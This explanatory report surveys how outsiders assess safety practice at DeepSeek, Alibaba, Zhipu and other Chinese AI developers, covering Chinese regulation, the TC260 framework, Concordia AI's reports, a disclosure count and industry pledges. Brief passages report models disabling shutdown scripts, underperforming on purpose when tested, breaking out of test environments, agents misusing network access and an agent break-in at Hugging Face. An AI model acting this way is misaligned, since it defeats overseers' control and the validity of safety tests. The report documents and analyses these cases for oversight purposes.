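# Outside assessments of safety practice at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and other Chinese AI developers

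## The Chinese developers, the rules they work under and who assesses them

A handful of Chinese companies train their own large general-purpose AI models. Research groups, government testing units, security firms, academics and occasionally rival developers try to assess these companies' safety practice, meaning what they do to find and reduce the risks of their models. These assessors focus mostly on frontier risk, which is the risk of severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with a cyber, biological or chemical attack, or the loss of human control over an AI system.

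### The developers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, became known worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 model. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, draws on conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model and intends to keep publishing its models for download.

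Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, is also based in Hangzhou. It develops the Qwen models, the latest of which is Qwen3.8, and has kept some of its models closed. Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference called that a business decision, not a technical or political one.

Zhipu is a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University. It goes by Z.ai abroad, and many sources use only that name. It makes the GLM models, and its shares trade in Hong Kong. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, when agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse the intrusion because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3.

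Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, the latest of which is Kimi K3. The other relevant developers are MiniMax of Shanghai, which makes the M series; ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot; and Tencent, which owns WeChat.

The best of these models are among the strongest that anyone can download, but they trail the best closed American models. Computing power is one constraint. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the international leaders, so frontier training still relies largely on Nvidia-class hardware that the labs reach through partners offshore. Even so, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face (those made by adapting an existing model) build on Chinese base models, according to *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, a podcast by the policy consultancy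 Trivium China. That figure counts adaptations, not users, but it shows that a safety flaw in one Chinese release could spread to many other models.

The Chinese developers' reach comes from open weights. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and modify its weights, the numbers the model acquires in training, though the training data usually stay private. A developer that instead keeps a model on its own servers, and gives users access through an app or a programming interface, can filter requests and answers, log what people do, close accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machine. Any protection the developer wants in an open-weight model has to be built in before release, and a skilled user can train it out again.

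Many Chinese developers offer the same model as downloadable weights and through their own apps. "DeepSeek" in a test report may mean either one, and the two can give different answers to the same dangerous question.

Chinese developers may not keep releasing model weights as openly as they do now. Lab leaders in Shanghai reported no government pressure to close their weights, but Reuters and the Financial Times reported in the same month that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models. In late October Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that reports on AI safety in China and tests models, described China's new AI export controls as "not the end of open weight" in the headline of its brief on them.

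### What an assessor can measure

An assessor may look at what a company says, what it does, or how its model behaves. A company can easily do well on one of these and badly on another, though people often treat them as one thing.

A company's statements, such as technical papers, policies, pledges and interviews, are the easiest evidence of its safety practice to collect. Outsiders mostly have to infer its conduct, including which tests staff ran before a release, who had the authority to stop it, and what happened after something went wrong. Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour, but the results are ambiguous evidence of the developer's practice. A model may refuse a dangerous request because its developer trained it carefully or because a filter on the hosted service caught the wording, and it may give no useful help with a weapon because it is too weak to do so. A company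 that tests thoroughly in private and publishes nothing can look the same from outside as one that never tested.

Assessors have settled on a few kinds of evidence of good practice. The best known is the safety framework, a document in which a company publishes which risks it tests for, what results it considers too dangerous, and what it does if it finds them. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. One edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, the South Korean firm Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Companies also revise their frameworks. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented Google DeepMind's third version, which covers more risk domains than before.

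A framework depends on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Evaluators set tasks that stand in for the harm, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and compare the model's success with a threshold or with human experts. They have to get past the model's refusals first, because a model may refuse a task it is able to do. This matters most for models with open weights, since users can remove the refusals without reducing the model's ability.

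The remaining signs are outside testing, in which the developer gives independent evaluators access, ideally before release; incident reporting, in which it discloses failures and break-ins; and whistleblower channels, through which employees can report dangers without losing their jobs. This checklist comes mainly from American and European developers and their critics. Chinese companies tend to regard setting safety standards as the government's job, so an assessor who uses the checklist in China also needs to know what the government requires.

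### What Chinese law requires

The main regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is false and harmful. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a company files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet, data and AI, before it launches a chatbot to the Chinese public.

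Providers do much of the testing themselves. Under an earlier technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, in the AGORA database of AI laws, companies assess their own services and submit the report when they file. A national standard from the Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), now fills that role. It was published in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. The letters GB/T mark it as recommended, not mandatory, but companies have little room to ignore it because it supports the filing process.

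Tech Jack Solutions, a commercial compliance site, gives the following pass marks. Reviewers check 4,000 items of training data by hand and scan a further 10% sample by machine, and more than 98% of that sample must pass. They ask the model 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The provider also keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Reviewers try 300 of these, and the model must refuse 95%.

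The definition of unacceptable content matters more than the percentages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents, found more than 30 named risks in the earlier technical document. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, are familiar everywhere, while others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* counted 31 risks in the draft national standard. The keyword library, one of the tools for catching them, covered only political and discrimination risks, and the drafters had removed the earlier document's reference to extreme frontier risks. A company that has filed successfully has therefore shown the state that its service controls content, but the filing does not show whether its model can help with a biological attack.

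The Measures also apply to services rather than models. Article 2 limits them to services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 counts access through a programming interface as a service. But a developer can train a powerful model and run it internally without filing, and no article deals with the publication of weights. The Measures also don't cover customers abroad, who, according to Graylin and colleagues, bring in a growing share of the Chinese labs' revenue.

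Officials may learn much that outsiders never see. Under Article 19, a provider must explain its training data, models and algorithms to inspectors on request, and the inspectors must keep commercial secrets confidential. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, who follows Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but, as in the United States, not to the public.

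### TC260's framework and loss of control

Frontier risk is covered mainly in non-binding guidance. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare it to the voluntary risk framework of the American standards agency NIST. They expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster, because a draft list of the standards needed to carry out the first edition appeared within four months. They also note that the 2025 edition acknowledges Alibaba, so at least one of the companies under assessment helped write the guidance.

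The wording on loss of control has grown with each edition. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the drafters could not rule out in 2024 that a future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and in 2025 they added the possibility of a sudden future leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this improvement will outrun human foresight and control. The risks the framework describes as inherent in models now include systems taking permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding their real abilities or refusing instructions.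 A boxed passage gives cases from industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script in order to keep working, performed worse on purpose once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour puts the validity of safety tests in question, which is a problem for anyone who judges a developer by testing its models.

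They write that outsiders can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, while users can remove those of open models and the developer cannot repair every copy.

It is uncertain how much force the framework has in practice. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a yardstick regulators can measure companies against, in a state television interview on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In a report on China National Radio's site 央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. But a CAC official acknowledged in the same report that there is still no regular professional testing of safety guardrails, or for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components.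 Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai that regulators still focus mainly on information control and that labs treat safety as a matter of compliance. Their evidence comes from conversations over a few days at one conference, though it is consistent with what the filing standard tests.

In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued guidelines requiring developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and reverse improper behaviour by AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Standard reports that a mandatory national standard on agent safety is being drafted.

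### Who assesses, and how

Outsiders assess the developers in four ways. One is to read what the companies publish. Concordia AI does this and reports on it in regular briefs and in *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition came out in July. Colville does similar work on the labs' technical papers.

Other researchers, such as those at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, start from two sets of industry pledges. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks, and METR's list of frameworks is one way to see which companies have done so. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic counterpart under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which has links to the state-affiliated think tank CAICT.

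More groups test models than carry out any other kind of assessment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests them for the United States government, and the AI Security Institute does so for the British government. In China, Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT run their own tests. Security companies, university groups and competing developers add many smaller studies.

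The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades AI developers on a common set of indicators. For the risk governance indicator, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, with the European Union's code of practice for AI. Signatories to the code agree to base decisions about development and release on whether the risk is acceptable, and to record who in the company is responsible for that risk.

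## What Concordia AI's reports find in the published record

Reading what Chinese developers publish doesn't require their permission, but it takes good Chinese and a lot of time. Concordia AI has done this since 2023 and puts the results in *State of AI Safety in China*, whose four editions came out in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026. The series also covers policy, diplomacy, technical research and expert opinion, and companies get a fairly small share of the space, such as 11 of 107 slides in the May 2024 edition.

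### Who Concordia AI is and who pays for it

Concordia AI is a social enterprise whose chief executive is Brian Tse. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024 edition), Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) divide its work into advising on AI safety and governance in China, building up technical safety research there, and promoting international cooperation. They describe it as independent, with no funding from any government or political group. It takes consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Zhou and colleagues disclose this on a conflicts-of-interest slide and say that no such payment was related to the report. But they don't name the companies, so a reader can't tell whether Concordia was advising a developer whose disclosures it was also judging.

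ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent AI safety work in China has almost no funding, in large part because of charity law. A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved local partner, supervised by the public-security authorities. In the years that followed, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% of it at home. Companies supplied 77% of Chinese charitable giving in 2023, compared with 7% in the United States, and most donations go to established causes such as health and education. Anyone in China who studies AI companies for a living will therefore probably end up taking money from companies or the state.

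Concordia has access that a foreign reader of company websites lacks. By 2024 it was deputy chief expert of the safety committee at the AIIA, the industry alliance that later published the December 2024 commitments. It ran a safety forum at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event records, and another at the 2026 conference, where the speakers included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Concordia also worked with that lab on a framework for managing frontier risks. It also has standing abroad. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its authors, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Concordia has briefed the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind on its findings.

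Concordia AI's 2024 findings on company practice all come from published papers, corporate reports and executives' public remarks, which don't give it access to companies' testing processes. Zhou and colleagues call companies' internal ethics and governance practices "largely a black box".

### The first two editions

The October 2023 edition covered six subjects, including how the labs govern themselves. Its main finding, according to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was that the Chinese government already had strong regulatory tools, including security reviews and a registry of algorithms. Officials weren't using these tools against frontier risks but could adapt them to do so.

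In the six months before May 2024, Shanghai AI Lab, Zhipu and DeepSeek all published new models with some explanation of their safety measures. Zhou and colleagues found that the three had tried to make their models follow human intentions and avoid toxic content, but found no tests for frontier risks.

The larger companies had meanwhile begun to write about those risks in general terms. Alibaba and Tencent published reports in December 2023 and January 2024 that dealt with frontier safety at some length, and Concordia knew of no earlier major reports on it by Chinese labs. Alibaba's report discussed robustness, embedding human values and watermarking AI output. Tencent's had a full chapter on aligning large models with human values and noted the resources OpenAI had set aside for the problem. In April 2024 Baidu's security team published an article on red-teaming, which means attacking one's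 own system to find its weaknesses. The article mostly treated red-teaming as a matter of content control and cited Chinese regulations, but it also described how OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for biological misuse. Chinese companies clearly knew what frontier testing looked like by then, but Concordia couldn't find any published results of such testing from the three labs that had just released models.

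### How an assessor codes a technical paper

For example, an assessor reading about DeepSeek-V2, one of the three models in the 2024 edition, looks for three things in the technical paper that came with the model.

The first thing an assessor looks for is any statement about safety. The DeepSeek-V2 paper describes alignment with human values as the company's ultimate objective. An assessor records this as a mention, since it commits the company to an aim but gives no information about the model. The second is a concrete measure, such as a description of safety training or a filter. Zhou and colleagues judged that the paper had none. The third is an evaluation, meaning that the developer tested this model and reported the result. The paper doesn't discuss testing the model on any safety benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions.

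Zhipu did somewhat better on the second item. It published a paper on training its ChatGLM models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. But Zhipu defined safety as avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content, so the safety measure in the paper has little to do with frontier risk. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, had also said he was working on "superalignment", or keeping very advanced AI in line with human values, though Concordia noted that Zhipu had not yet published any research on it.

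Shanghai AI Lab claimed that a new version of the same training method reduced reward hacking in its InternLM2 model. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. The technical report did not indicate how the lab had measured the improvement.

Classifying the published work is harder because the Chinese term 人工智能安全 covers both AI safety, meaning the prevention of broad harm from AI systems, and AI security, meaning the protection of those systems from attack. When a company says it carried out an 安全 evaluation, it might have tested for political content, leaks of personal data or help with a chemical weapon. Concordia writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear and leaves out topics such as protecting model weights from theft. An assessor who always translated the term as "safety" would credit companies with much work unrelated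 to frontier risk.

The hardest judgement is what to write when a paper reports no safety tests. Concordia's entry for DeepSeek-V2 carefully describes only what the paper leaves out. The heading over the same group of slides goes further, saying that the three labs "appear to have taken little action on frontier AI safety". That may be right, but the labs could have run safety tests without publishing them.

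### The 2026 edition and a count of 857 releases

Concordia AI announced the latest edition of *State of AI Safety in China* in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Ng and Tse wrote the report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026. Readers can search Concordia's database of safety papers and research groups on a companion website.

Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China that July, discussed Concordia's work in *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. According to a chapter title in the episode notes, five of ten companies publish safety evaluations. The notes don't name the companies or list the risks evaluated. They also don't attribute the figure to Concordia, so it could be Labenz's own tally. It is best treated as unconfirmed.

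In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of Chinese AI models with published safety tests. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) traces the story to a Reuters report of 9 October. The second and third rows of the table below are calculated by subtraction from the published figures.

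| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A test result, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A test result, available only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result that qualified | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Arab48's Arabic-language *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives the fullest account of the coding rules. The researchers assembled 741 product models and 116 research models, recorded each one's release date and licence and whether its weights were available, and searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for safety results. A document counted only if it gave a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that the company had trained or evaluated the model for safety did not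 count, and a result for a main model did not carry over to its other sizes and versions.

Under these rules, the DeepSeek-V2 paper, as Concordia described it, would get no credit. DeepSeek's more recent statements would add little. In a public document on how it builds its models, the company says it runs safety evaluations and attack tests and is developing internal systems to manage risk. This is more specific than an aim, but it includes no result that anyone could match to a particular release.

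The rule on sizes and versions greatly affects the percentage. If a developer releases a model in eight sizes and publishes safety tests only for the largest, SemiAnalysis credits it with one release out of eight. This is reasonable because a smaller version can behave quite differently from the one the developer tested, and users can download either. But it lowers the score of any company that releases many variants. SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide up their models differently. The percentage also depends on the period covered, which goes back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when there was far less public pressure to publish safety results.

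The 3.6% figure could be accurate even if half the companies publish evaluations. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each. If five of them each published results for six models, the total would be 30, one fewer than SemiAnalysis found. A count of companies shows which ones have ever published an evaluation, but the share of releases shows that a user is very unlikely to find test results for a particular model.

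Two other findings from the same study are more informative about frontier risk than the headline percentage. Only nine results were available by launch day, and for an open-weight model, later results cannot affect the decision to publish the weights. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous capability tests spanning cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. A company could still have published tests for one or two of these risks, but if Labenz's five companies are among these developers, none of their evaluations covered all three for a frontier text model.

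The study gave no comparable figure for American developers. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or model cards for some of their major launches. Those companies would probably also score lower if every variant counted as a separate release, so we can't tell from the 3.6% alone how far Chinese disclosure lags behind.

Counting test results also misses some of what companies disclose. Since the 2026 edition's cut-off in June, headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter have mentioned a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi, a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work against reward hacking by agents. Most of these are changes in conduct or organisation, and none would necessarily come with a test score. Colville, who reads technical papers for accounts of things going wrong,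 found descriptions of agents using network access that their test environments had left open, and in some cases crashing internal infrastructure. He found no account of an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or causing an incident in someone else's systems. These passages appear in papers about capabilities and training, so an assessor who looked only for a safety section would miss them.

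Companies can also remove material they have published. Zhipu once kept a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which it said were already public. According to Colville, the company later took the ledger off its website and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Anyone assessing Zhipu's disclosures would therefore get different results before and after the removal.

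### Why university papers say little about companies

Concordia also counts research papers, and the number has risen quickly. Zhou and colleagues counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over seven months of 2023, then nearly 15 a month over the next six months. By mid-2026 the figure had reached 50 to 60 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution, which is eight to ten times Concordia's 2023 average. Labenz puts the increase at more than tenfold because he starts from a couple of papers a month. He estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month.

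As of 2024, the database included only preprints and papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or with AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI accepted that this would leave out many safety papers on smaller models. The same research can count if it is done on a large model but not on a small one, so part of the growth may reflect researchers moving to large models along with the rest of the field.

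Most of this research comes from universities. In 2024 Concordia identified 11 key groups, each with at least one senior researcher who had three papers in the database. It treated the last two or three authors on each paper as senior, because they usually direct the research. It had counted 13 groups in October 2023, under a looser standard. Eight of the 11 had a leading researcher with a major research honour, and of those eight only Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's Responsible AI team belonged to companies. Microsoft is an American firm, and researchers based in the United States had done the ByteDance team's relevant work. State-backed institutions also contribute a good deal. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for about one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk.

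A university paper usually reports a new method or tests a model that someone else has released. Neither requires the developer's cooperation, and the developer doesn't have to act on the findings. Some papers have company co-authors, such as a study of hidden backdoors in AI agents by researchers from Peking University and Tencent's WeChat AI team. Even these papers reflect the interests of one research team, and the people who decide whether to release a model may never have read them.

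The clearest example in Concordia's material is Shanghai AI Lab. Around the start of 2024 its researchers published two safety benchmarks. SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on subjects including biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and FLAMES tests for harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Yet the lab's technical report on InternLM2, from the same period, covers mainly performance tests and includes no safety benchmark. The timing may partly explain the omission. But if a lab's safety benchmarks are missing from its own model report, a university paper is even weaker evidence of what DeepSeek or Moonshot does before a release.

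The papers show that Chinese companies could hire people in the country who know how to run frontier evaluations, and that they have published tests to use. A developer that reports no such evaluations can't easily blame a lack of domestic expertise.

### Self-report and the question of tilt

Concordia depends heavily on what companies say about themselves. In December 2023 Ni Xingjun, a senior vice president at Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff worked on ethics. Zhou and colleagues said they couldn't verify this, but suggested that the claim was partly supported by Ant's work on an international standard for testing the security of language models, whose lead authors were all Ant employees. That work shows that Ant has some staff who know the subject, but it is very little evidence of whether the share is 20%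 or 2%, or whether those people can delay a product.

Critics might also suspect Concordia of a favourable bias, because it promotes international cooperation on AI and a picture of China as a serious partner helps that cause. The Carnegie Council's podcast with Ng and Tse, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), introduces their work with the Council's own summary that AI safety in China "is much more advanced" than people generally appreciate and that international coordination is therefore quite possible. A reader could easily get the same impression from Concordia's summary of its findings. The May 2024 edition opens with two slides of key findings, which lead with the growth in safety research and mention that industry associations focus mostly on content and data security. The slides leave out the finding that three labs had released models without reporting any frontier tests, which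 appears more than 70 slides later.

Some of the report's judgements lean the same way. Concordia inferred from senior researchers' honours that their groups were likely to produce high-quality safety work, though it conceded that honours are an incomplete and lagging measure. It also rated the AIIA's safety committee as the alliance's most active on frontier safety. Concordia advises that committee, but mentions this only near the end of the slides.

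The LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* describes the same record far more bluntly. It argues that DeepSeek did "no documented safety testing whatsoever" before it released the weights of its V3.2 model, and that none of the leading Chinese companies had published a safety policy. On testing, the post differs from Concordia mostly in tone. Both describe an absence of documents, and the word "documented" in the post, like "appear" in Concordia's heading, allows that DeepSeek may have done testing it did not publish.

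Concordia answers doubts about its independence by disclosing its fees and saying that its authors believe their analysis is objective. Its publications are a better defence. The 2024 edition says that DeepSeek's paper lacked concrete safety measures and that Zhipu had published nothing on superalignment. Concordia also runs a public platform, in Chinese and English, that scores the risks of 47 frontier models and places Chinese models behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic on safety. The Cognitive Revolution considers it telling that a Beijing organisation can publish this on the open internet without apparent difficulty. This is fairly good evidence that Concordia can publish unwelcome results about Chinese companies. It is weaker evidence that its emphasis is balanced, since an organisation can report every bad result and still put the good news first.

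## Checking the industry pledges against what firms did

When a company signs a pledge, outsiders can assess it against a standard it has accepted. If an assessor marks a Chinese developer down for lacking a document that Anthropic publishes, the developer can reply that nobody in China agreed to publish one, unless it signed a promise to do so.

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, have signed both the international Seoul commitments of May 2024 and the domestic commitments of December 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba have signed only the domestic ones.

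### What 17 companies promised in December 2024

CAICT, the state-affiliated think tank, says in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that it drafted the domestic commitments and published them through the AIIA, the industry alliance. Seventeen companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

The English text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists companies by their registered names. DeepSeek appears as Beijing DeepQuest, MiniMax as Shanghai Xiyu, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Beijing Volcano Engine. The other signatories were Alibaba, its affiliate Ant, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, 01.AI, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Several signatories don't train frontier models. Moonshot and StepFun,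 which train their own large models, were not on the first list.

The signatories made six promises:

1. **Safety teams.** Each company names someone responsible for AI safety and security and sets up specialist teams to assess risks. It also defines "realistic" risk baselines, takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models, and manages risk throughout development and deployment.
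2. **Testing.** Red-teaming experts test models before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. **Data protection.** The company looks for data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted material in the training data. It encrypts operational data and stops its models from leaking private information.
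4. **Infrastructure security.** It monitors the hardware and software that run its models, attacks them regularly to find weaknesses, and has a plan for responding to incidents.
5. **Transparency.** It discloses its safety governance measures and tells the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. **Research.** It studies the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and shares its findings.

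Very little in these pledges concerns frontier risk. The testing clause lists fields where companies sell AI and doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons. The closest the signatories came to addressing loss of control was a promise to research "uncontrollable elements". A company could fully test a medical chatbot for wrong answers, as pledged, without learning whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen.

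### How the Seoul commitments differ

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu, signed the original Seoul text. They promised to publish safety frameworks setting out how they would measure the risks of their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. According to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, developers must also define when a severe risk is "deemed intolerable". In extreme cases, they must not develop or deploy a model if they cannot bring its risks below the thresholds they set.

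The best-known comparison of the Chinese commitments with the Seoul commitments is Singer's (2025) *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Singer found strong similarities, including some identical wording, and thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones. The table compares the two.

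| Subject | December 2024 commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Companies define "realistic" baselines | Companies define when a severe risk is intolerable |
| Published framework | Not required, though companies disclose their governance measures | Required |
| Halting development or release | No promise | Companies stop if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds |
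| Testing | Red-teaming before each release or update, with an emphasis on reliability | Red-teaming to identify severe threats |
| Open-source models | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific line |
| Data and infrastructure | Two of the six commitments | Less extensive |
| Deadline | None in the text | The Paris summit of February 2025 |

The first row is the easiest to misread because a baseline can be mistaken for a threshold. A baseline is a minimum, chosen by the company, that a model has to meet, while a threshold in the Seoul sense marks the point where a danger becomes serious enough that the company must act. A Chinese developer could use the refusal rate required for filing as its baseline and keep the promise without measuring any frontier risk. The December text also doesn't specify what a company should do with a model that fails.

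Singer noticed this difference too. He suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to use AI for economic growth and was worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He also wrote that signatories of both texts promised red-teaming to identify severe threats. However, the published English version of the Chinese testing clause mentions red-teaming but not severe threats.

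The Chinese text is better on open models, since the December signatories at least accepted that releasing one requires its own safety measures. But "appropriate" measures could be anything from a warning in the licence to months of testing.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. According to Singer, the organisers had approached others beforehand, and their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, when the British government updated its list to 20 companies. CAICT also counted 20 in September 2025, so the list apparently did not grow in the seven months after Paris. Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, though both had invested in Zhipu and MiniMax.

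### The later rounds

CAICT quickly followed up on the domestic pledge, asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying it out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. According to Concordia AI, CAICT referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. Concordia took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation.

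The results came out in July 2025. CAICT says that 18 companies disclosed what they had done under the six commitments and gave 43 examples covering team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Only 17 companies had signed at first, so at least one of the 18 must have joined later or disclosed without signing. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed. China Daily reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still refers to 17.

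The disclosures are fairly thin, though they show that the companies did something after signing. Eighteen companies reporting on six commitments could have given 108 answers, so 43 examples would cover at most 40% of them if each example concerned one company and one commitment. CAICT calls the examples "typical" practices, though, so it may have selected them from a longer list. The companies also wrote the material themselves. CAICT proposes that the industry use testing in future to make sure disclosures are true and have practical effect, which suggests that nobody had checked them this way by January 2026.

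CAICT's report describes some of what the signatories have in place. Tencent and Alibaba have set up bodies to govern AI safety, and China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and tries to break into it, and a Tencent laboratory has built a tool that scans 30 kinds of AI component for vulnerabilities. These examples fit the promises on safety teams and infrastructure well, but there is a gap on frontier risk. CAICT advises developers to decide in advance how much of that risk they will accept, but its example is OpenAI. For Alibaba, it cites compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

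CAICT also acknowledges that a safety team may have little influence. It writes that AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, whose safety staff find it hard to coordinate the research, legal and IT departments also involved in managing AI systems. An assessor who confirms only that a company has a safety team therefore learns very little about whether that team can delay a launch.

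On 26 July 2025, during the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, CAICT's president Yu Xiaohui launched a revised version with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another government-affiliated think tank. The Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) carries the full text in both languages. The revision has seven commitments, of which the new one is international cooperation on AI safety. The research commitment now includes a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings.

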